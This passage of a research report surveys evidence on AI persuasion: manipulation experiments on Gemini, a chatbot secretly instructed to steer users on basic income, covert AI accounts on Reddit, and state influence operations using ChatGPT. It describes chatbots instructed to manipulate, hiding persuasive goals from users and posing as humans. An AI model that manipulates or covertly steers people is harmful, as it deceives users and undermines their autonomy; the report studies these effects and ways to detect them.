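A risk estimate based on attitudes alone could be wrong in either direction. Suppose 40 people in 100 already support a cause. A chatbot that gets eight of them to sign a petition, without changing anyone's opinion, has no effect in an attitude experiment. Another chatbot might convert five opponents who then do nothing, and it would score as more persuasive in the same experiment. Attitude experiments could also direct attention to the wrong models or prompts. A safeguard that made chatbots' replies less dense with facts might reduce attitude change without affecting mobilization, though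 nobody has tested this.

### Propensity and efficacy

None of these results shows whether a chatbot persuaded people fairly. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure this in nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy).

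Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue for one side but not to deceive. For the remaining third, the researchers told the chatbot to use specific manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition, ask for professional advice or commit part of their bonus, depending on the subject. They learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

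To measure propensity, the researchers had a second AI model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the other chatbot. The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which an AI played the participant. In these, a chatbot with no side to argue for used such cues in 1.9% of its responses, while one with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate used them in 22.3%. Having a goal was apparently enough to bring out some manipulation. The 22.3% rate is also more than twice the 8.8% found in conversations with real people, so the simulations are a poor substitute for them.

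The table shows how often people did what the chatbot or the cards favoured, calculated from the study's counts. The rows on changing sides include only people who began on the other side.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
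| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested part of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up part of the bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On public policy, telling the chatbot to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its responses with manipulative cues but made almost no difference to what people believed or did. The gap in petition signing was 1.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Across three subjects and four outcomes, the manipulative chatbot and the other chatbot differed detectably in only three of twelve comparisons. All three were about beliefs on money or health, and the manipulative chatbot had the larger effect in each. The researchers did not count cues in those two subjects, so it isn't clear how much more manipulative the chatbot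 was there.

The link may be weak partly because some of these tactics put people off. People were less likely to adopt the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to adopt it where the chatbot maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

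Another reason may be that manipulation is hard to count. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary raters did worse, with agreement slightly below chance. Errors this frequent would hide part of any real link between manipulative cues and changes of mind.

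The chatbots had their largest effects in finance and their smallest in health, but part of that difference comes from the comparison group. The comparison group's health cards looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards on policy or finance. Participants also found the chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. Even where the manipulative chatbot changed which supplement people preferred, it had no detectable effect on whether they sought advice or paid for a trial.

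Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to sign, pay or seek advice on policy and health, even though fewer of them became more certain of their existing view. These comparisons pool the chatbot groups with the card group, so they show that people in India responded differently to the whole task, not that an AI persuades them more easily. Even so, a figure from one country is a poor basis for an estimate about another.

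### When a change of mind is an improvement

Akbulut and colleagues divide the harm from manipulation into two kinds. Process harm occurs when someone tries to bypass a person's reasoning, which wrongs that person even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the person forms a belief or takes an action that is against their own interests. The EU's AI Act focuses more on outcome harm, since it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

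In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. Of those using an ordinary search page, 22% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books. Fewer than one in four of the chatbot users noticed any bias.

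This looks like manipulation if judged by the process, but the evidence of a bad outcome is much weaker. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in exchange for the book, about a third kept the book, whether or not a chatbot had promoted it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots. The effect also didn't require secrecy, since 56% of people still chose a sponsored book when the researchers warned them beforehand and labelled the sponsored books.

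The process standard lets a developer look for manipulative tactics before releasing a model, and so before it harms anyone. But the standard depends on recognizing those tactics, which even experts struggle to do consistently. It can also miss a chatbot that presents only the facts on one side.

An outcome standard is closer to what people fear, but someone has to decide which outcomes are bad. The DeepMind measure of efficacy avoids that decision by counting every move towards the side the chatbot argued for, so talking someone out of a risky investment counts the same as talking them into one. The researchers treat efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm, but a high score shows only that the chatbot could change minds.

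When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure whether persuasion moves people towards it or away from it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. People chose the answer it argued for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Honest persuasion raised people's accuracy and earnings compared with taking the quiz alone, and deceptive persuasion lowered both.

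The size of an effect is little evidence of which of these has happened. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them. Checking each claim for accuracy isn't enough either. When standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories, an instruction to use only truthful arguments reduced its effect from 11.9 points to 4.6. About 6% of its claims were still false, but much of the remaining effect probably came from true statements chosen and arranged to mislead.

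Most political questions have no established correct answer. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose to judge AI influence against what citizens conclude when they have time to deliberate. They use the deliberative poll as their standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question opposing experts, and then give their opinions again. People who disagree about taxes might still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

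Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four such polls, held in the US between 2019 and 2023 and covering 65 proposals. They then had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI models, either about one of the same topics or about travel. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, but not among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale after deliberation in the polls, but it did not narrow detectably after the AI conversations.

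This is encouraging evidence about ordinary chatbots with no political goal, but it provides little information about chatbots instructed to campaign. The benchmark could test those too, but it compares only where opinions end up. A chatbot that used lies to push people the same way as the citizens' discussions would therefore pass, and one with a good argument that the citizens never heard might fail. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ and advise against training models to match the polls. The polls can also become outdated, so they left out immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. More than half of the 65 proposals concern how AI chatbots should behave, so there is less evidence on ordinary politics than the total suggests.

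### Harms that experiments cannot produce

Ethics rules prevent researchers from testing the most serious cases. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they used invented products and small sums of money. Costello and colleagues asked people to write posts about conspiracy theories but did not have them publish any. They also followed each misleading conversation with a correction, and in the first experiment people ended up believing the theory about six points less than at the start. The correction protected participants but made it impossible to find out how long the false belief would have lasted.

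The experiments that measured real actions used harmless causes, such as protecting trees and helping children, while the evidence about harmful acts comes from hypothetical choices. Nobody knows how well a result carries over from a tree petition to an act such as threatening an election official. People might resist far more when the act is plainly wrong, in which case the petition results would overstate the danger. The results could also understate it, because a hostile campaign would not need ethics approval and could stay in touch with someone for months, invent evidence and choose vulnerable targets, none of which these experiments allowed.

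DeepMind's researchers treat small harms in the laboratory as an indicator of larger harms outside it, and the company uses the same kind of experiment to check its models against a capability threshold for manipulation. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's summary of the research, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The company is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence.

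## Persuasion in ordinary use

In almost every experiment described so far, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. A company that wanted to influence its chatbot's users would instead have to wait for them to bring up the subject, or have the chatbot bring it up unasked, as Grok did with South Africa in May 2025. Velez and colleagues tested a cautious version of this, in which a chatbot argued about universal basic income over eight weeks, but only when a conversation gave it an opening.

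### A hidden instruction

The researchers built a platform that worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to use the platform for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would know it well before any persuasion began. Participants' average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

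On 4 August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. One group of 1,422 used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's existing view of basic income. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the point fitted naturally. A second group of 1,106 used an ordinary chatbot throughout. The remaining 632 also used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

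That open conversation is a standard survey experiment inside the field experiment. People from the same population answered the same questions about the same policy in both experiments, so a difference in sample or subject cannot explain why one method persuaded more than the other.

Over the eight weeks, participants chose their own subjects and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Basic income should have been easy for the chatbot to promote, because few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and a conversation about jobs or household budgets can lead to it naturally.

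The hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The researchers describe the smaller effect as statistically significant, but only just. They had registered a one-sided test in advance, which checks only for movement in the intended direction, and the ordinary 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. Weekly single-question surveys showed no detectable effect in any of seven weeks and no sign of one building up. The study is therefore weak evidence that the hidden arguments had any effect, but much stronger evidence that any effect was small. Even at the top of the interval, eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted opinions only about a fifth as much as one open conversation.

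### Few openings and brief mentions

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to come across basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% had seen a mention. The researchers calculate that reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks.

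The study's counts show where the opportunities went.

| Over eight weeks, per person in the hidden-persuasion group | Average number |
|---|---|
| Conversations on any subject | 65 |
| Conversations with a possible opening for basic income | 18 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot mentioned basic income | 2.2 |
| Conversations in which it argued the side it was assigned | 1.2 |

Velez and colleagues stress that ordinary use offers few openings to bring up basic income. The chatbot's infrequent use of those openings seems to have limited its reach at least as much, because it raised the subject in only about one in nine of the conversations that seemed to offer one. Software identified the openings, and many may have been poor ones. Still, a chatbot instructed to raise the subject more readily would probably have reached more people.

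Low reach is only part of the explanation. As the first section showed, even the people who received an argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The mentions must have been weak or their effects worn off before the final survey.

In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, against 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion were proportional to length, a quarter of the words would produce an effect of about 0.09, not far from the estimated 0.068. But then people who received more mentions should also have moved further. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet there was no detectable difference in how far their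 opinions moved, perhaps because a few passing remarks do not add up to an argument.

Arguments against basic income lost the most persuasive effect when they were reduced to an aside. In the open conversation, supporters of the policy moved further (0.42) than opponents did (0.22), but with hidden persuasion they moved less (0.022, against 0.057 for opponents). The chatbot raised the case against the policy less often than the case for it, and when it did, it often began by conceding the policy's benefits.

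Timing may explain another part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but a hidden mention could be weeks old when they measured its effect. Among the 24% of respondents who had an opening in the day before the final survey, the effect adjusted for exposure was 0.14, or two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Among those with an opening in the previous week, it was 0.087. This suggests that the effect fades, but the margins of error overlap, and people who chat about money the day before a survey may differ from other respondents.

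The researchers' earlier test on social media helps to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of brevity. The chatbot also hid its aim there, but the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media, and opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations. Hidden persuasion can evidently work when the whole conversation is about its subject. The effect was between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth to the eighth week, and by about the ninth week it was down to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. There is no such record for basic income, because the researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, when the initial effect was so small.

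### What users noticed

People in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 each). Their opinion of the chatbot changed about three or four times as much as their opinion of basic income.

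Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers. That is plausible, but the evidence is what people said they would do. Over the eight weeks, the group sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the platform just as much. The researchers also added the questions about bias late and treat them as exploratory.

A company that wants more influence than this has to mention its subject more often or argue for it at greater length, and either makes the effort easier to spot. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one on how much the model was trying to persuade them. The researchers also had a model use the open instruction to answer 437 messages that had led the hidden persuader to raise basic income. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the open replies 0.41 standard deviations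 lower.

Grok is the extreme case. It inserted its claims into conversations about baseball, so it did not need a relevant topic, but this also made the steering obvious. The episode confirms that a widely used chatbot can start pushing a political claim on people who never asked about it. It cannot be used to measure persuasion, because there was no control group. Nobody has tested the wide range of behaviour between Grok's and that of a chatbot limited to one discreet mention per conversation, and a company set on influencing its users would presumably choose something in that range.

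Such a company would still leave evidence, because a chatbot can only persuade through what it writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. This would have easily caught Grok's behaviour. Outsiders would have to ask many more questions to detect an instruction like the one used by Velez and colleagues, which showed up in 3.4% of conversations.

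### Why the true risk could be smaller or larger

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be. Opinions about basic income are weakly held, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to have ten conversations a week, and redesigned the home page when too few openings for persuasion appeared.

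Other features of the study limited how persuasive the chatbot could be. The researchers gave it a deliberately mild instruction and changed nothing else, whereas a developer could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources. The study lasted only four weeks, while some people have used ChatGPT for years. Participants had also read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that warnings given just before a conversation roughly halved its effect, but a line in a consent form read weeks earlier probably does less.

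The sample could bias the result in either direction. Of the voters the researchers emailed, fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Of those who entered the experiment, 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states, and 52% were Democrats, compared with 39%. Highly engaged voters tend to be harder to persuade, but people who agree to use an unfamiliar chatbot for three months may be unusually open to what it tells them.

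### How many people it takes to see one point

When the researchers treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no ballot, hidden persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.36 points. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study, so a true effect of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance here.

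Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the usual significance threshold plus 0.84 for 80% power). With 2,566 respondents, the standard error on the ballot question was 1.36 points, so the smallest effect this study could reliably detect was about 3.8 points.

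Detecting a true effect of one point would require a standard error of about 0.36. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of people, so the study would have to be much larger:

2,566 × (2.8 × 1.36 ÷ 1)² ≈ 37,000 people

For an effect of a tenth of a point, which could still decide a very close election, the same formula gives 3.7 million.

The study needed almost two thousand emails for every person who completed the final survey. At that rate, 37,000 respondents would take about 72 million emails, roughly twice the number of registered voters in the three states. An AI company would not have to recruit anybody. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, cites OpenAI's report of roughly 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025, and fewer than one in a hundred of them would be enough for the larger experiment. AI companies, whose influence people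 worry about, are therefore also the best placed to measure small effects. They would still have to find out what users think afterwards and find a defensible way to run a political experiment on their own customers.

Researchers can get a more precise estimate from a smaller sample by asking people how strongly they agree instead of whether they would vote yes. A scale can detect small changes in opinion that a yes-or-no question would not, which is why the same respondents produced a borderline result on the opinion index and a completely inconclusive one on the ballot question. But researchers then have to convert scale points into votes, and the conversion rate varies by issue, as the first section showed.

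### How often people bring up politics

If hidden persuasion depends on openings, it matters how often people give a chatbot one. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations that Americans had with Claude during one week of September. Two months later, its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day. The newsletter Free Systems used other Anthropic data for *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026). Zu classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections.

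| Source | Period | What counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Systems | April–May 2026 | Politics and public records, as one of 189 topics | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic | A week in September 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly | 5.75% |
| Anthropic | The same week | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic | The same week | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
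| Anthropic | Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly | About 10% |
| Anthropic | Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | Over 5% |
| Velez and colleagues | August–September 2026 | The midterm elections | 0.7% |
| Zu | 2023–2025 | Politics, including government services | 3.9% |

The share of conversations counted as political depends on the definition at least as much as on the date. Zu counts a request for help with an official form as political, and in the largest of the three collections only 4.8% of the political conversations were about elections and voting. The software also applied the label too broadly, since human coders disagreed with almost a quarter of the messages it labelled political. Politics appeared in 18.7% of the one collection made up of conversations that people had chosen to share publicly, so none of these figures describes chatbot users in general. Claude's users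 may also differ from ChatGPT's.

People talk to Claude about politics more around elections. According to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May 2026, compared with states that voted later. The share of conversations about elections or voting then rose roughly tenfold between late September and Election Day. That share also rose before the 2024 presidential election, from under 0.5% of Claude's use to just over 1% in the final weeks, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. An average over a quiet week therefore understates how many chances a chatbot has to persuade people when persuasion would matter most.

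A small share of conversations can also involve a much larger share of people. If someone has 65 conversations in eight weeks, as participants in the field experiment did, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about elections, the chance that at least one is about elections is 28%. This is an upper limit if the overall rate stays at 0.51%, because some people talk about elections repeatedly and others never do. In the field experiment, the chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations. Those mentions would have reached 89% of the group if every conversation had been equally likely to include one, but they were clustered and reached 60%.

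Most people who bring up politics with a chatbot want information. In Zu's data, 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument. Only 3% of the political conversations in the Free Systems analysis ended in advice or a recommendation. A chatbot could still influence people when it explains where two candidates stand, because it has to choose which facts to include.

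Some voters ask chatbots to help them decide as well as to explain. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT, comparing candidates with his own values. Other voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for minor contests that get little news coverage. Anthropic found the same pattern on a larger scale, with people much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision when it concerned a judicial race or a ballot measure.

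Velez and colleagues argue that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably engaged and hard to persuade. This is convincing for a presidential race but much less so for a county court election, where even a keen voter may know neither candidate. Someone who asks a chatbot about such a race has raised the subject, has no firm opinion and wants a long answer. The hidden persuader mostly lacked these advantages. No experiment has yet measured how far a slanted chatbot could sway these voters.

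A chatbot can also influence people when no one has steered it. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing leaning, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much. The field experiment could not detect this effect because its chatbot always argued against the user's view.

### What campaigns achieved before chatbots

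Researchers have long found that persuasion has small effects in ordinary conditions. In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments found larger changes in attitude than surveys did. Political scientists have since run many randomized trials of real campaign methods.

Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. Some experiments found persuasion when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it faded. *On or off topic?*, a study of targeted political advertising, gives one reason for such results. By election day, voters have heard so many campaign arguments that one more makes little difference.

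Advertising is slightly more effective. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political advertisements and found small effects on opinions of the candidates, regardless of the message or audience. Velez and colleagues consider their result for hidden persuasion, 0.05 points on a five-point scale, comparable to those effects. The comparison somewhat overstates the relative effect of the advertisements, because participants in the advertising experiments were shown their assigned advertisement, while many of the chatbot's users never encountered its argument. Among those who did, the shift was 0.09 points. However, the chatbot's argument concerned a policy on which few people have firm views, and those views should be easier to change than an opinion of a presidential candidate.

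A discreetly steered chatbot seems to be about as persuasive as an advertisement for the people it reaches, and perhaps a little more. But a campaign pays to put each advertisement in front of voters, while a company can change its chatbot's instructions for every user at almost no cost.

### The experiment on Reddit

A different field experiment found much larger effects. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there to have it challenged, and anyone who succeeds in changing it receives a symbol called a delta. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the first results.

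For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was published from an account posing as an ordinary member. The researchers randomly assigned each post to receive one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies were based only on the post. Personalized replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

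Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time and generic replies 17%, so the profiles made no detectable difference, much as in the survey experiments. The rate was 9% for replies from the specially trained model and just under 3% for human members. The personalized replies had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's most successful debaters.

The comparison with human members is the weakest part of the study. The researchers randomly assigned posts among three kinds of AI reply, but not between AI and people. The human average also includes comments typed in a few seconds, while each AI reply was chosen as the best of 16. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the posters had deleted the rest. If people who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates are too high.

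A delta is also only modest evidence of persuasion. Members award one in public for an argument that changes even part of their view, and nobody asked them later whether the change had lasted. They had also invited strangers to argue with them, so the obstacle that made the chatbot fail in the basic income experiment was absent. The 17% and 18% are best read as effects among people who were looking for a counterargument.

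The forum's members had not agreed to take part in the experiment and did not know about it. The university's ethics committee had approved it, and the researchers planned to tell the community only after it ended. Velez and colleagues, by contrast, told their participants beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have weakened the effect they were trying to measure. The Reddit experiment avoided this problem by deceiving people and secretly profiling them. Only a short summary of that experiment has been published, so outsiders cannot check the analysis in detail.

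The summary reports that the AI accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, in four months, and that no member of the forum suggested a machine might have written the accounts' comments. A survey experiment could not have produced this observation.

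## What influence operations leave behind

The Zurich researchers knew which Reddit comments were theirs, but when a government or a hired firm runs the fake accounts, outsiders first have to find them, then work out who is behind them and whether anyone paid attention to them. Most of the public evidence comes from companies whose products the operators used. A social media platform can see which accounts posted what and who reacted. An AI company can see the prompts, and sometimes the progress reports that operators ask a chatbot to polish for their superiors.

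### What investigators can count

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers four covert influence operations that the company found on ChatGPT. Investigators searched the internet for posts that matched what the accounts had generated or described. They could count the posts, languages, followers, views and shares, as well as the accounts and platforms that carried the posts. They also looked for news sites that had picked up the material.

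One of the four operations supplied content to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular drew over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular drew 57 views and came from an account with 827. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but OpenAI reasonably concludes that an account's following probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. An audience still takes time or money to build, even when another thousand tweets cost almost nothing to generate.

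High view counts can also be weak evidence of influence. A Russian operation called Stop News ran a YouTube channel with an AI newsreader, and the channel got about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI (2025) saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them, and the operation's main account on X had 172 followers.

Investigators rarely learn what an operation cost. The Rybar user had ChatGPT work on plans for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. But that figure came from a sales pitch, and OpenAI could not find any matching activity on the ground.

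### Who was behind it

Attribution, the work of establishing who ran an operation, usually starts with the country and may never get further. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. They wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign of it. But an article on the institute's website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its parties, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so a machine had probably translated the article from Russian or a related language.

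OpenAI also checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, and some of the copies named the wrong author. Fortune (2026) investigated the site independently and found that at least two listed experts had died before the institute existed. One listed author learned from Fortune that the site was using her name. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank.

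This evidence does not show who paid for the campaign. OpenAI said the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia, but that is a claim about location. A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

Hired firms make attribution harder still. One campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI traced it to users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and connected the Pakistani activity to a group that works for hire. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups. The first probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify its employer.

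### What AI did for the operators

The user behind one Russian operation had ChatGPT write long, fluent articles about African politics that praised Russia and criticized Ukraine, Britain and the United States. A manager sent edits and feedback in Russian. News websites in several African countries published many of the articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The operation did much worse on Facebook, where one page had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. The articles got their audience from the news sites, and nobody outside those sites knows how large it was.

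A second operation shows that an AI company's refusal may achieve little. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, but the posts had almost no audience. None of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views, and its most successful meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108.

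The same user's reports describe a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in one province alone. The operators used Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines for monitoring, translation and writing. One update listed over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these posts, or less than 0.3%, drew over 300 shares or comments.

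But some of these operations did not need an audience. The user described spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and claimed that other targets had posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could match the obituary to posts from 2023 but could not verify most of the claimed effects. If those effects are real, they are serious harms that view counts would not measure.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America built around a fake "Social Research Center". The operation recruited local people who did real research, apparently without knowing whom they worked for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts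 Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material. The Iranian operation in the same report relied on seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026).

AI saved the operators work in each of these cases, but any reach they had depended on things a language model does not provide, such as editors who accept an article.

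### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually have no survey of the people an operation reached, and often do not know what it was meant to achieve. Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) therefore proposed ranking operations by how far they spread. Nimmo was then at the research company Graphika and later joined OpenAI, whose reports use the scale.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Cases that OpenAI rated |
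|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Chinese campaign against US tariffs and technology policy |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | "Nine-emdash Line", a Chinese operation from 2025 |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar (top of the category); Burke Institute (lower end) |
| Four | Mainstream media carry its material | The Godsin articles and the Rudnev campaign (both low in the category) |
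| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | The Social Research Center, the first that OpenAI has disrupted at this level |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | None of the operations described here |

The scale relies on data that anyone can observe and check from the moment a post appears. Brookings, which published the scale, presents it as a way to assess an operation without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour. Measuring whether an operation changed minds would require knowing what people thought beforehand, who saw the material, and what they would have thought without seeing it. An investigator who discovers a campaign halfway through has none of this information. Even Category Six does not require an operation to change minds, because a government can respond to one that persuaded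 nobody.

A category records the furthest point an operation got to, which may be a poor guide to how many people it reached. The Rudnev campaign's Facebook pages had a few hundred followers and typical posts got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news outlets in Argentina published some of its articles. The campaign therefore ranks above Rybar, despite Rybar's 1.4 million subscribers. The steps between categories also have no fixed size, so it makes no sense to average category numbers or to call Category Four twice as bad as Category Two.

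*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the broader criticism that the scale suits operations that try to go viral and works less well for others. Two examples are the harassment of Chinese dissidents and the "Pravda" network, which publishes pro-Kremlin articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), the network's intended readers seem to be the programs that collect training data for language models. Counting human readers would make such a network look like a failure even if chatbots were repeating its claims.

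### A propaganda site before and after AI

Threat reports describe operations that used AI, but not what the same operators would have achieved without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a case that allows a before-and-after comparison. DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Around 20 September its operators began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because some articles were published with the model's notes still in them.

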